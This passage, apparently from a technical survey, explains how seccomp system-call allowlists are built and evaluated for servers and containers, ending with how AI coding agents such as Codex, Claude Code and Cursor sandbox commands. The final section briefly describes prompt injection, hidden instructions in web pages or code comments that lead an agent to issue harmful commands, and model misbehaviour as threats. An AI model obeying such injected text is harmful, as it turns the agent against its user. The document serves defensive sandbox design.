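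Only P2's filter checked system-call arguments. It let the watchdog write only to standard output and two log files, and it allowed only short writes because buffer-overflow attacks usually need long ones. When P2 tested the limit with a long message, the message went through because P2 had forgotten to call the function that installed the filter. Without that test, the program would have seemed to work perfectly.

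Most of the others knew that seccomp can check arguments but thought doing so was not worth the trouble. P3 pointed out that a rule for IPv4 addresses would break if the server moved to IPv6. Nobody restructured the watchdog to open its files and connections before the filter took effect, although that would have allowed a shorter allowlist. P2 had about half an hour left but did not want to change a program just to suit seccomp.

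Seven people are too few to estimate how often developers make any of these mistakes, and Alhindi and Hallett do not claim that their results generalise. The developers were also working on somebody else's program, with researchers watching, and P4 and P5 received hints. The single session with ChatGPT is weak evidence of what current models can do. The study is better evidence that the task is hard, since experienced people disagreed about a program two or three pages long.

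### Recording a program's calls

Recording usually takes four steps:

1. Start the program with a tool that logs its system calls.
2. Use the program as its users would, or run a set of automated tests.
3. Collect the names of all the calls in the log, leaving out those made before the filter will take effect.
4. Permit these calls and refuse all others.

Write Sᵢ for the set of calls in run i. The list after m runs is

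L = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ.

The filter wrongly refuses any call that the program needs in some situation it meets but that is not on the allowlist. Recording another run can add calls to the list but cannot show that the list is complete.

P5 ran into this problem with the watchdog. Each log entry takes 28 or 30 bytes, so a log that starts empty passes the 200-byte limit after seven or eight checks, or about 15 seconds. P5's first recording stopped before then, so it did not include the rename call. The filter built from it worked for a few rounds and then killed the program. P5 found the cause only after a hint from the researchers.

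A longer recording would have solved that case, but some calls depend on rare events. After finishing the task, P7 saw the filter kill the watchdog for calling restart_syscall, which the kernel uses to resume an interrupted sleep. P7 could not reproduce the failure.

### What a recording of Nginx misses

Ghavamnia and colleagues went through the web server Nginx by hand and found three features whose system calls a recording would probably miss:

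| Feature | Calls that only this feature uses | When Nginx uses them |
|---|---|---|
| deleting old files from the cache | unlink | when the cache is full |
| showing the contents of a directory | lstat | when a visitor requests a directory, usually by typing its address |
| upgrading Nginx without dropping connections | getsockopt, getsockname | when the new version takes over the open connections |

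Nginx runs a separate process to manage its cache. A recording will capture that process starting up, but it will miss the call to unlink unless the process has to make room in the cache during the test. Recording for a week instead of an hour doesn't help if the test requests the same few pages all week. The tester has to know that the cache has a limit and request enough different files to reach it.

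If the filter refuses unlink, Nginx will appear to work until the cache fills up, perhaps weeks after installation. Refusing getsockname will cause a failure only during an upgrade, which may be an urgent security fix. An administrator who has dealt with one such failure has a good reason to turn the filter off.

### Coverage and reduction in container studies

Recorded allowlists can exclude most of the kernel's system calls. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2019) recorded the calls that eight popular containers, including Nginx and several databases, made during automated tests (*Practical and effective sandboxing for Linux containers*). The resulting lists permitted 66 to 105 of the kernel's 373 calls. New calls stopped appearing within two minutes.

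The researchers estimated that the recordings covered 96.4% to 99.8% of the calls, depending on the container. They split each log at random into ten parts, built a list from nine of them and compared it with the list from the whole log. This checks whether more of the same activity would have added calls, but it cannot detect calls that the tests never triggered. The tests for Nginx ran only 13.7% of its code.

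A different check gave a much lower figure. Wan and colleagues found 64 system calls in Nginx's own source code, but the recording contained only 34 of them. This probably understates the coverage, because some of the other 30 may belong to features that the container never uses. Even so, the 97.5% estimate for Nginx from the split logs is not the probability that the list is complete.

The lists also contained calls that the programs themselves did not need. Docker's example container, hello-world, only prints a message and exits, but 22 of the 24 calls in its recording came from Docker's own start-up code, which runs after the filter is in place. The list for hello-world can hardly be shorter unless Docker changes the order of these steps. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes SPEAKER, a tool that uses separate lists for start-up and normal running,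 which removes more than half of the calls for containers that store data.

Wan and colleagues also recorded arguments. Nginx had always requested 1,024 bytes in one type of recvfrom call, so the filter permitted only that length. This stopped a real attack that made Nginx request far more. A filter that checked only call names would have allowed the attack, because Nginx needs recvfrom for ordinary traffic. Checking file names was less successful because a separate process had to read them from the program's memory. This cut Nginx's throughput by about 27% and brought back the race that defeated Janus.

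One way to find more of the missing calls is to vary the conditions. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, ran containers with many combinations of Docker settings and workloads. For the 15 containers with the largest gains, this revealed 16.5% more calls on average. The database Redis shows how ordinary the causes can be:

| Change in conditions | Additional calls |
|---|---|
| Docker adds a small process to manage the others | setpgid, rt_sigtimedwait |
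| clients read and write data | fsync, fdatasync, fadvise64 |
| clients write data in bulk | writev, shutdown, sync_file_range |

The container does not start without the calls in the first row, and Redis cannot reliably save its data to disk without those in the second.

BEACON scores a proposed list L by the share of tested conditions in which the container would work:

score = (number of conditions x with E(x) ⊆ L) / (number of conditions tested),

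where E(x) is the set of calls and capabilities that the container used under condition x. Suppose an administrator tests ten combinations, and two of them need writev. A list without writev can then score at most 0.8. The administrator may accept that if nobody will use those two combinations, or if writev has a history of serious bugs. The score makes the trade-off visible, but it says nothing about conditions that nobody tested.

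Kang and colleagues also checked the lists against 45 known vulnerabilities. On average, BEACON's lists protected 87% of containers from a given vulnerability, compared with 60% for lists from program analysis (covered in the next section). Part of that advantage comes from leaving out calls that a container might need later, so BEACON's lists are also more likely to break a container.

Recording also assumes that no malicious code runs during the recording. If the image already contains such code, the code's calls end up on the allowlist. Both studies recorded in advance in a test environment, which at least keeps outside attackers away.

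Wan and colleagues suggest that developers record the system calls their software makes during its normal tests and publish the list with the image, since developers know the rare cases better than users do. Administrators can also test a draft list with seccomp's LOG action, which records unlisted calls and lets them run. The filter doesn't protect the program during this trial, but real users exercise features that the developers' tests missed.

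### When a library update breaks a correct list

Programs mostly make system calls through the C library, and the library's developers can change which calls it uses. A library update can therefore make a complete allowlist incomplete, even if the program itself hasn't changed.

In 2017, version 2.26 of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, changed its open function to use the system call openat instead of the older open. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (2017) describes a working filter that failed after this change because it permitted only open, which has a different system-call number. The change made sense for glibc because newer processor designs offer only openat, as arnd (2017) explains in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*. glibc also assumes a minimum kernel version. Once every supported kernel has a call, the library stops checking whether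 the call works and drops its fallback code.

For newer calls, glibc still has a fallback, and the filter's error code determines whether it runs. ENOSYS means the kernel does not have the call, while EPERM means the caller may not use it. This difference broke many containers in the summer of 2021.

Version 2.34 of glibc began to create threads with clone3. If the kernel answers with ENOSYS, glibc uses the older clone instead, but it treats any other error as final:

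| Filter's response to clone3 | What glibc does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ENOSYS | tries clone | the program gets its thread |
| EPERM | gives up | the program cannot create threads |
| kill the process | nothing | the program ends |

Docker's filter returned EPERM for calls it blocked. In *Dnf does not work in Rawhide docker container*, Maxwell G (2021) reported on 30 July that the image for the upcoming Fedora 35 could no longer install software. The error message began with "Couldn't resolve host name", which suggests a network fault. The cause, a failure to start the thread that looks up the name, appeared only at the end of the line.

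Docker's filter checks clone's flags to stop containers from creating new namespaces, but it cannot check clone3's flags, so Docker could not simply permit clone3. A user in the same discussion posted a modified profile that permitted it unconditionally. This got Fedora's installer working again but also let any container create a user namespace. Docker's own fix, described in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, was to return ENOSYS for clone3, as Chromium also does.

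runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, already had a rule meant to prevent such failures. It returned ENOSYS for any call numbered higher than every call in the profile, assuming the profile's author could not have known about it. For lower-numbered calls missing from the profile, it returned EPERM, assuming the author had left them out deliberately. Docker's profile omitted clone3, number 435, by oversight but included newer calls such as close_range, number 436, so runc returned EPERM for clone3.

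The fix took months to reach everyone. Fedora had patched its Docker package by mid-October, and Docker 20.10.10 included the fix. At the GNOME desktop project, Piotrowski reported that the shared build machines had the new version but some jobs still failed. Those jobs used a second container tool inside the first, and the second tool's profile did not include clone3.

An earlier dispute shows why it was difficult for glibc to treat EPERM like ENOSYS. The call faccessat2 tests whether a process may access a file, and some container software refused it with EPERM. But a Linux Security Module can also return EPERM, in which case the error is the correct result. If glibc then fell back to its older, less accurate method, it might report that the program could use a file when it could not. Weimer (2020), in *[RFC] Linux*, drafted code for glibc that would make further calls to work out where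 the error came from. Christoph Hellwig, a kernel developer, called a related proposal "completely insane" and wanted the container specification fixed instead. glibc 2.33 adopted faccessat2, and Vorel (2021), in *[RFC PATCH] Linux*, reported that the change broke containers on hosts with older software. By then, according to a reply to Vorel, developers had agreed that container software should return ENOSYS for unknown calls.

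Returning ENOSYS blocks the call just as EPERM does, so the filter loses no protection. But once glibc stops supporting kernels without clone3, its developers can remove the fallback, and filters will then need another way to let programs create threads.

### How few programs confine themselves

With this much work involved, few developers do it. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of packages for four operating systems in 2023. They looked for seccomp and Landlock on Linux, pledge and unveil on OpenBSD, and Capsicum on FreeBSD, which takes away a process's access to file names and leaves it with descriptors. They also counted confined processes just after a fresh installation had started:

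| System | Packages that use a mechanism directly | Share | Confined processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 406 of 59,893 | 0.68% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 | 0.62% | 16 of 137 |
| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 | 0.14% | 3 of 47 |
| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 | 1.48% | 33 of 36 |

Across all four systems, the share of packages is about 0.6%. No package used Landlock except in tests and a sample program.

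These shares are a rough measure. Some packages contain only documentation and need no sandbox, and 97 of the 406 counted for Debian are different versions of Firefox. The search also missed programs that a launcher or container platform confines from outside. Between 17% and 45% of packages depend on another package that uses a sandbox, but that sandbox may protect only a small part of what they do.

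The package counts also leave out programs that the BSD projects develop as part of the operating system. On OpenBSD, pledge and unveil are most common in those programs. In *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) tracked adoption across 19 OpenBSD releases and found that it grew almost linearly. Developers had adapted many programs before the two calls officially appeared in a release. OpenBSD recently added both calls to three more network tools. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that adopting such techniques is not necessarily as troublesome as the literature often suggests.

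A simpler interface is the obvious explanation. Alhindi and Hallett compared the sandboxing code in gmid, a small server that supports several systems. Its seccomp sandbox took 549 lines, while pledge and unveil together took 96. The wallpaper program xwallpaper uses seccomp to imitate pledge, permitting the same 69 calls that the promise `stdio` covered at the time. OpenBSD's `stdio` has since grown to 71 calls, and a copied list doesn't update automatically.

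But simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. gmid needed only 28 lines for Capsicum, yet FreeBSD has the lowest share of all. On OpenBSD, the same two calls confine 33 of the 36 processes that run after start-up but appear in fewer than 2% of the packages that other people write. The interface is identical, so the difference must lie in who maintains the program, what it does, or both.

Complicated filters do not put off everyone who tries seccomp. About 80% of the packages that use it on Debian and Fedora check arguments, compared with one developer in seven in the later study. Those packages include browsers and virtual machine software, whose developers have strong reasons to put effort into a sandbox. The network tool arping permits only nine calls on Linux and restricts the arguments of several, which makes its seccomp sandbox stricter than its pledge sandbox.

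The most convincing explanation is that OpenBSD's developers treat confinement as part of maintaining a program. They know the code, can rearrange it to need fewer rights, and control the library underneath. They still make mistakes, and OpenBSD 7.9 corrected one in the unveil list of ssh-agent, which holds users' login keys, so that the program could remove its socket when it exited. P1 and P5 forgot a similar exit path, but here the people who found the mistake could fix it in the same source tree. On 30 September 2026, a developer changed rpki-client, which checks internet routing data, to open a resource earlier. According to the change log of OpenBSD (2026), the program then no longer needed the promise `unix`, so the developer removed it.

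## Deriving allowlists by analysing the program's code

A recording can miss rare calls, such as the one Nginx makes when its cache is full. But the instructions that lead to such a call are still in the program, so a tool can find the call by reading the code. Researchers call this *static analysis* because the program does not have to run.

The analysis starts at the program's entry point, normally its main function, and works out which functions the program can reach from there. Write f₁ to fₙ for these functions and S(f) for the system calls in the code of function f. The allowlist is

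L = S(f₁) ∪ S(f₂) ∪ … ∪ S(fₙ).

A typical tool works in four steps:

1. It builds a *call graph*, which links each function to every function it may call.
2. It replaces each C library function with the system calls behind it. For example, the library's open stands for openat.
3. It follows the links from main and collects the system calls on the way.
4. It writes a filter that permits those calls and refuses all others.

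### A program with one indirect call

Most functions call others by name, which makes the links easy to find. But a C program can also store a function's address in a variable, known as a *function pointer*, and later call whatever function the pointer refers to. Suppose the file-sending program finishes its work with such an indirect call:

```
main:         on_finish = sync_log
              spare = rename_log
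              log = open("log")
              send_file()
              on_finish(log)
              exit()
send_file:    open, read, socket, connect, write, close
sync_log:     fsync     (takes a number)
rename_log:   rename    (takes a structure)
run_command:  execve    (takes a number)
old_setup:    on_finish = run_command
```

Nothing calls old_setup, which is left over from an earlier version, and nothing uses spare. The pointer on_finish therefore always refers to sync_log. Leaving start-up aside, the program needs eight calls: the seven from the first section and fsync, which forces data onto the disk. The length of the list depends on how the analysis treats the pointer:

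| Functions that on_finish might call | Targets | Calls on the list |
|---|---|---|
| none, because the analysis ignores the pointer | none | 7 |
| any function whose address the program stores | sync_log, rename_log, run_command | 10 |
| only those that take a number | sync_log, run_command | 9 |
| only those that take a number and whose address reachable code stores | sync_log | 8 |

If the allowlist has only seven calls, the filter blocks fsync and the program fails at its last step. The program works with nine or ten calls, but an attacker who takes it over can then use execve.

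### Why no tool can always produce the exact list

Suppose a program searches for a number with a certain property and calls execve if it finds one. The execve call belongs on the allowlist only if the search ever succeeds, and no algorithm can determine that for every such program.

Tools therefore try to make errors in one direction only. Let T be the set of calls that the program can really make. An analysis is *sound* if

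T ⊆ L,

so that the filter never refuses a legitimate call. Its *precision* is the share of L that is also in T. A list of every call in the kernel is perfectly sound but useless, so much of the research is about making sound lists shorter.

Function pointers are a major source of excess system calls in the allowlist. Ghavamnia and colleagues used Andersen's algorithm, a standard method for working out what each pointer in a program may refer to. It reported 136 possible targets for one indirect call in the Apache web server, but a manual check by the researchers found that only seven could run. Each of the other 129 may add its own system calls to the allowlist, along with those of every function it calls.

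One problem was that their version of the algorithm did not distinguish between different calls to the same function. Nginx allocates memory for many purposes through one function, so a pointer stored in one piece of memory can appear to be stored in others. The algorithm also ignored conditions. Some of Apache's code calls an optional function only if a certain pointer is set. That pointer was never set in the version of Apache they analysed, but the algorithm still reported targets for the call, including a function that uses execve.

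The researchers removed many false links with the two rules from the last row of the table above. They compared argument types only for structures, because C converts freely between number types. The rules reduced the links in Nginx's call graph from 38,200 to 11,500 and let the researchers remove execve from Apache's allowlist. The analysis took three minutes for Lighttpd, a small web server, but more than nine hours for Bind, a DNS server.

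A much faster method gives lists of similar length. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents Chestnut, whose compiler component assumes that an indirect call may reach any function with matching argument and return types whose address the program stores. It does not track pointers. This is crude, because read and write have the same types, so a program that needs one may be allowed both. But it added only about eight seconds to compiling Nginx, whereas Andersen's algorithm had turned a one-minute job into 83 minutes. Chestnut's list for Nginx had 105 calls and the slower tool's had 104, although the two teams used different C libraries.

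### Filters for whole containers

People who run containers often have only the compiled programs. Confine, the tool from the first section, needs source code for the C library and for programs written in Go, but not for most other software. It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts the container and records for 30 seconds which programs run. The image for the database MongoDB, for instance, runs bash, chown, find, id and numactl during set-up.
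2. It lists the C library functions that these programs and their other libraries use.
3. It looks up the system calls behind each function in a table, which has to be built only once for each version of the C library.
4. It adds system calls that the programs make directly and those that Docker needs to start the container.
5. It blocks everything else.

The recording in step 1 only identifies programs, so it does not have to exercise their features. If the container first starts a program after the initial 30 seconds, the administrator has to name it. Confine also needs separate tables for glibc and the smaller library musl, because the same function can make different system calls in each.

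Confine made 51 known kernel vulnerabilities unreachable beyond those covered by Docker's default filter, but a typical container gains protection from far fewer, because Ghavamnia and colleagues counted a vulnerability if the filter for at least one of the 150 images blocked it. Of the 51, 26 require ioctl and two require madvise, each of which only one image could do without. Seven were unreachable in more than 130 images. The filters blocked waitid, the call behind the Chrome escape, in 114 images.

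All but four of the images worked with their filters. The Go analysis failed on two, and the source code for another Go program was not available. The fourth, the search engine Elasticsearch, makes system calls from Java in a way that Confine does not examine. For Nginx, Confine permitted 160 calls, while Wan and colleagues had recorded only 76. The number that Nginx can use is probably between the two.

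Confine writes its result as a denylist, so its filter permits any system call added to the kernel later, as Flatpak's did. It could block these new calls without any new analysis by refusing calls by default and listing the required ones.

### Finding the call number in compiled programs

In a compiled program, a tool has to find the number that each system-call instruction will receive. If the program loads the number just before the instruction, the tool can read it there. Wrapper functions make this harder. The C library's `syscall` function, for instance, takes the number as an argument, so its one system-call instruction can make any system call.

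Suppose a program makes system calls through a wrapper function that takes the system-call number as an argument. One part of the program calls the wrapper with 39, for getpid, and some code that never runs calls it with 59, for execve. A tool that looks only inside the wrapper finds no number and leaves getpid off the allowlist. A tool that collects the numbers from all callers permits execve as well. A precise tool has to find the callers that the program can reach and read the number each one passes.

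Sysfilter, Chestnut and B-Side all derive allowlists from compiled programs. According to *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024), sysfilter traces the system-call number only within a single function. Chestnut's binary analyser traces it back through at most 30 instructions and has a special rule for glibc's wrapper. If a function doesn't itself determine the number, B-Side treats it as a wrapper and continues the search in its callers.

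B-Side works out each system call's number with *symbolic execution*, which steps through the code while treating unknown values as symbols, as in algebra. This method can follow a number through memory, where simpler methods lose track of it. But the possible paths can multiply too fast for the analysis to finish. B-Side limits them by first searching backwards from the system call for code that might set the number, then stepping forwards only along the paths it found.

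Thévenon and colleagues ran the three tools on 557 programs from Debian. In the table, the failures for Confine come from its own test on container images:

| Tool | Input | How it finds the calls | Wrappers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine | container image, source of the C library | looks up the library functions in use | reads the number where a program uses the C library's wrapper | 4 of 150 images |
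| sysfilter | compiled program that can load at any address | traces the number within one function | misses numbers from other functions | 448 of 557 programs |
| Chestnut | C source or compiled program | reads it in the source, or traces back 30 instructions | rule for known wrappers only | 247 of 557 |
| B-Side | compiled program | symbolic execution across functions | detects them and follows their callers | 116 of 557 |

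Nearly all of B-Side's failures were analyses that did not finish within three hours. sysfilter and Chestnut failed on almost all of the 231 programs with their libraries built in. For programs that load their libraries separately, B-Side's lists had 55 calls on average, compared with 96 for sysfilter and 274 for Chestnut. Each average includes only the programs that the tool could analyse, so the three averages cover different sets of programs.

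The researchers also compared the tools' lists with the calls that six well-known programs made during their own test suites. B-Side missed none of these calls, whereas both competitors missed some. The researchers combined precision with *recall*, the share of the observed calls that a list contains, in a single score:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

B-Side had an average F₁ score of 0.81, sysfilter 0.53 and Chestnut 0.31. With no calls missed, a score of 0.81 means that roughly two thirds of the calls on the list appeared in the tests. F₁ is a questionable measure for a filter, because it treats a missing call, which can crash the program, much like an unnecessary one. The comparison also relies on calls recorded during tests, so a tool loses points for correctly including a call that the program can make but the tests never trigger.

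Developers get better results from their own tools than competitors get from the same tools. Canella and colleagues report that Chestnut's binary analyser permitted 106 system calls for Nginx, but Thévenon and colleagues found that it permitted more than 268 for each of their six programs, including Nginx. A different build or setting may explain the gap, but neither paper resolves it.

Canella and colleagues tested sysfilter on the Redis database and found that its default mode listed only 12 calls, compared with 74 in a mode that assumes any function may run. The default mode had wrongly discarded the program's main function. However, they tested a version of Redis with its libraries built in. Sysfilter's developers do not claim to support such programs, so the result is weak evidence about the programs sysfilter does support.

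### How tools for sound analysis still miss calls

A sound method helps only if the tool implements it correctly. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) reports 11 faults, confirmed with the developers, in the tool that Ghavamnia and colleagues built for servers. Seven could leave required calls off the allowlist. For example, the tool missed calls made through the syscall wrapper, some calls written directly in machine instructions, and libraries that glibc loads to look up users and host names.

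Programs that load libraries while running cause a similar problem, because the library's name may be in a configuration file rather than in the code. Apache's module for encrypted connections needs 14 system calls that the rest of the server does not. SysPart first tries to find the library names in the code. If that fails, it runs the server with the intended configuration and records the libraries the server loads.

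Chestnut also has a recording step to fill gaps. When Canella and colleagues ran the database sqlite3 through its test suite, they had to add 13 calls that the binary analyser had missed. They attribute such omissions to unfinished parts of the prototype. They also ran Nginx with a filter from the compiler component on a real web server for six months, and the server handled about 100,000 requests without a violation. That is only about 550 requests a day for one website, so the trial provides little evidence about features that the site did not use.

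### Lists that shrink after start-up

A server typically reads its settings, opens its network port and starts its worker processes, then answers requests until it shuts down. It is most exposed to attackers while answering requests, when it no longer needs some of the system calls it used during start-up. A process can tighten its seccomp filters but not loosen them, so a server can install a second, shorter allowlist just before it starts serving.

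Ghavamnia and colleagues call their method *temporal specialization*. Someone who knows the program marks the function where it starts serving requests, and the tool collects only the system calls reachable from that function. They compared the resulting lists with those from *library specialization*, which keeps every call that the program and its library functions might need at any time.

To measure the filter's effect on attacks, researchers collected 567 samples of *shellcode*, the short instruction sequences that attackers run after taking over a process. They swapped in equivalent system calls to produce 1,726 variants. A variant failed if the filter blocked any call it needed.

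| Server | Calls permitted throughout | Calls permitted while serving | Variants blocked with the longer list | Variants blocked with the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | 53% | 72% |
| Apache | 105 | 79 | 63% | 85% |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | 53% | 72% |
| Bind | 127 | 85 | 72% | 78% |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | 72% | 77% |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | 68% | 76% |

The study's best-known result is that temporal specialization disabled 51% more security-critical calls than library specialization. The researchers checked 17 calls that attackers often use on each of the six servers, for a total of 102 cases. Library specialization blocked the call in 35 cases and temporal specialization in 53. The greatest benefit of temporal specialization was that four of the servers could do without execve while serving. Lighttpd and Redis needed it only for options that are off by default. All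 six needed mprotect, which can make memory executable, so none of the filters stopped attacks that relied on it.

The choice of starting point can cause errors too. For Bind, the researchers chose a starting function that returns when the server shuts down. Bind then runs clean-up code that calls epoll_ctl, which the filter blocks, so the server ends abruptly. SysPart avoids this by including the code that runs after the main loop ends.

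SysPart also finds the starting point automatically and needs no source code. It lists the loops in the compiled program, runs the server briefly, and picks the outermost loop in which each thread spends most of its time. This worked for all six servers. In Memcached it also found six loops in auxiliary threads. Those threads matter because an attacker who controls a restricted thread may be able to make an unrestricted one perform a forbidden call.

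SysPart's lists were on average only 8% longer than those from a corrected version of the source-code tool, but for Apache and Nginx the extra calls included execve. As a result, SysPart stopped 42% of the shellcodes on Apache, compared with 78% for the source-code tool.

### Leaving out features that are switched off

Apache's encryption module can run an external program to obtain random numbers. This option requires execve while Apache is serving, so temporal specialization must permit execve whenever the module is loaded. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) examined the settings in Docker images for WordPress, Drupal and MediaWiki and found that none used the option.

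C2C bases a program's system-call filter on its settings. The programmer names the data structures that hold the settings and marks the point where the program has finished reading them. C2C then finds the conditions in the code that depend on these values. When the program starts, C2C checks the actual values, discards the branches that cannot run, and installs a filter that allows only the system calls the remaining code needs. If it cannot work out a condition, it keeps both branches.

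| Program and settings | Calls without C2C | Calls with C2C | Change to execve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache for WordPress, while serving | 103 | 97 | newly blocked |
| Wget, no options | 92 | 78 | newly blocked |
| Wget with an external password program | 92 | 92 | none, because Wget needs it |
| Tar, extracting an archive | 97 | 94 | none |
| OpenSMTPD, a mail server | 109 | 109 | none |

Tar uses execve only for archives on other machines, so it could otherwise do without the call, but C2C could not analyse the condition. C2C also delays a program's start, by anything from about one second for small programs like Wget to 100 seconds for the database PostgreSQL. The delay matters little for a database server that may run for months, but an extra second is noticeable in a download tool that often finishes in less. An attacker who can edit the configuration file can switch a feature back on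 and restart the program, so the file has to be read-only.

### Switching filters as the program changes state

A list that only shrinks is less useful for programs that alternate between different kinds of work. B-Side can divide a compiled program into phases automatically, but the gain was small. It found 15 phases in Nginx, four of them tiny. In the other 11, where Nginx spends nearly all its time, B-Side still permitted 79 to 83 of the 93 calls on the full list.

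*Transparent Temporally-Specialized System Call Filters* (Rossi, Beretta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the kernel to switch between lists. The developer names the functions that mark a change of state. Small extended BPF programs detect when a thread enters one of these functions and apply the list for the new state. Neither the application nor the kernel code has to change, but an administrator has to load the BPF programs.

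The new system adds more overhead than seccomp. Apache handled 3,460 requests a second without a filter, 2,720 with seccomp and 2,390 with the new system. The figures for Nginx were much closer, at 3,090, 2,990 and 2,930.

Each state's list comes from recorded runs rather than from the code, so it can lack rare calls. Allowing a list to grow again also removes seccomp's guarantee that a thread cannot regain calls it has lost. An attacker who controls a thread could try to regain them by jumping to a function that marks a less restricted state.

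### Measures that disagree

The number of calls removed is the easiest measure to report, but it can mislead. In tests, temporal specialization removed seven calls from Nginx and 19 from Lighttpd, yet the share of shellcode variants blocked rose from 53% to 72% for both. C2C removed only six more calls from Apache, but these included execve.

Counting blocked kernel vulnerabilities can even reverse the order. Canella and colleagues checked Chestnut's lists against 175 known ones:

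| Program and analyser | Calls permitted, of 349 | Vulnerabilities blocked |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, compiler | 63 | 33% |
| git, compiler | 82 | 34% |
| sqlite3, compiler | 92 | 63% |
| sqlite3, binary | 102 | 33% |

The compiler's list for sqlite3 is almost 50% longer than its list for FFmpeg but blocks nearly twice as many vulnerabilities. The binary analyser's list for sqlite3 has ten more calls than the compiler's and blocks about half as many vulnerabilities. Some calls expose many known vulnerabilities (26 for ioctl in Confine's results), so a few entries can greatly change how many a list blocks.

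The amount of kernel code that stays reachable is closer to the definition of the attack surface. Write K(s) for the kernel functions that the call s can run. If the list L no longer permits s, the only functions that become unreachable are those in

K(s) that are in no K(t) for any t still in L.

The system calls accept and accept4 both take an incoming connection and share most of their code. Removing accept while permitting accept4 shortens the allowlist but hardly reduces the attack surface. Confine used a call graph of the kernel to decide whether a filter makes a faulty kernel function unreachable. But the kernel uses many function pointers, so its graph has the same kind of excess links as an application's.

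In their later C2C paper, Ghavamnia and colleagues considered this mapping too conservative and switched to a list of vulnerabilities matched to system calls by hand. They report 88 blocked vulnerabilities, including 32 that earlier methods missed in at least one program. Because the method changed, the 88 are not directly comparable with Confine's 51. A filter also cannot remove unused code inside a permitted call. SHARD, a 2021 system cited in the C2C paper, instead specialises the kernel itself according to context.

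A tool scores better on all three measures if it leaves out calls that the program needs. The faulty 12-call list for Redis would get excellent scores on each. The same bias favours recorded lists such as BEACON's. A fair comparison also has to report how often each filter breaks the program.

### Attackers who use a different call

Some system calls do the same or nearly the same job as others. A filter that refuses execve but permits execveat still lets an attacker start a program, and the same problem arises with accept and accept4, chmod and fchmodat, and sendto and write. To block an operation, the filter has to refuse every call that can perform it.

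Rajagopalan and colleagues measured how much this matters with 535 shellcodes. They counted a shellcode as stopped either if the filter refused any call it used, or only if no permitted equivalent could replace a refused call. For Nginx, the results were:

| Tool | Stopped if the attacker changes nothing | Stopped if the attacker uses equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | 35% | 13% |
| SysPart | 54% | 30% |
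| temporal specialization, corrected | 68% | 48% |

In the original study of temporal specialization, the filter for Nginx blocked 72% of the shellcode variants. That study counted every variant separately, but an attacker needs only one that works, so the 48% figure is the better estimate of protection against someone who adapts the shellcode.

Even that figure covers only direct replacements. An attacker who cannot run the program cat to read a file can open and read it with a few more instructions. Without execve, the attacker may still be able to write a file into the folder of cron, a service that runs commands at set times. Writing the file takes only open, write and close, which almost every server needs. Cron then runs the attacker's commands outside the filter. File permissions or a Landlock rule can stop this by denying the server write access to that folder.

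## Sandboxes for AI agents that run code

In an AI coding agent, a language model proposes a shell command, software on the user's machine runs it, and the model uses the output to propose the next command. An agent asked to fix a failing test may write a script, run it and delete it within a minute. Whoever sets the sandbox policy cannot analyse that script beforehand, because it does not exist yet.

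If an agent can write and run any program, the set T of calls that the confined code can make includes every system call in the kernel, so the only sound allowlist is the entire system-call table. Building the allowlist from a log of an earlier task doesn't solve this, because the log contains only the calls that task needed.

A developer could instead permit only the calls that normal development work requires and accept that some unusual scripts will fail, but that list would also be long. Package managers open network connections and change file permissions, compilers and test runners start other programs, JavaScript engines create executable memory, and debuggers use ptrace. A single list that covers all of these tools would probably look much like Docker's default profile.

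Developers can more easily decide in advance which files a task may change and which servers it may contact. For example, a fix to one project should rarely need to write elsewhere on the disk. Allowlists for coding agents mostly cover files and servers.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans for misuse by the user, bad behaviour by the model, and attacks through files, tools or web content. Those attacks include *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment. The attacker does not need a memory bug to take over the process, because the model issues the harmful commands. According to InfoQ, Anthropic holds that training, instructions and automatic checks can influence a model's behaviour but cannot guarantee it, so the environment has to set the hard limits.

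### How Codex, Claude Code and Cursor confine commands

An agent can also ask the user before running any command whose name isn't on a trusted list. But it's often hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. `npm test`, for example, runs whatever the project's settings specify, and the agent can edit those settings. The company behind the code editor Cursor explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that it chose to build a sandbox instead of a very detailed allowlist of commands.

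OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also have sandboxes for shell commands. This table shows their standard settings on the user's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Claude Code documentation by Anthropic, and Cursor's *Run Modes*:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | yes | no | yes, in the recommended mode |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
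| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Landlock, with bubblewrap as a fallback |
| Commands can read | nearly the whole disk | nearly the whole disk | nearly the whole disk |
| Commands can write to | the project and temporary folders | the project and a temporary folder | the project and temporary folders |
| Network | off | approved domains only, starting with none | a built-in list of domains and any the user adds |
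| Agent needs approval to | write elsewhere or use the network | contact a new domain or leave the sandbox | run a command outside the sandbox |

Codex has its own sandbox on Windows, while Claude Code runs commands there without one unless the user installs it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

*Bubblewrap* is a small Linux tool that lets an ordinary user run a program in its own namespaces. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes how Codex uses it. If the agent wants to run the Python test tool pytest with the network off, the sandbox is set up as follows:

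1. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file tree read-only.
2. It mounts the project folder again, this time as writable.
3. It makes certain folders inside the project read-only again, including `.git` and `.codex`.
4. It gives the command its own process numbers and a network namespace with no outside connection.
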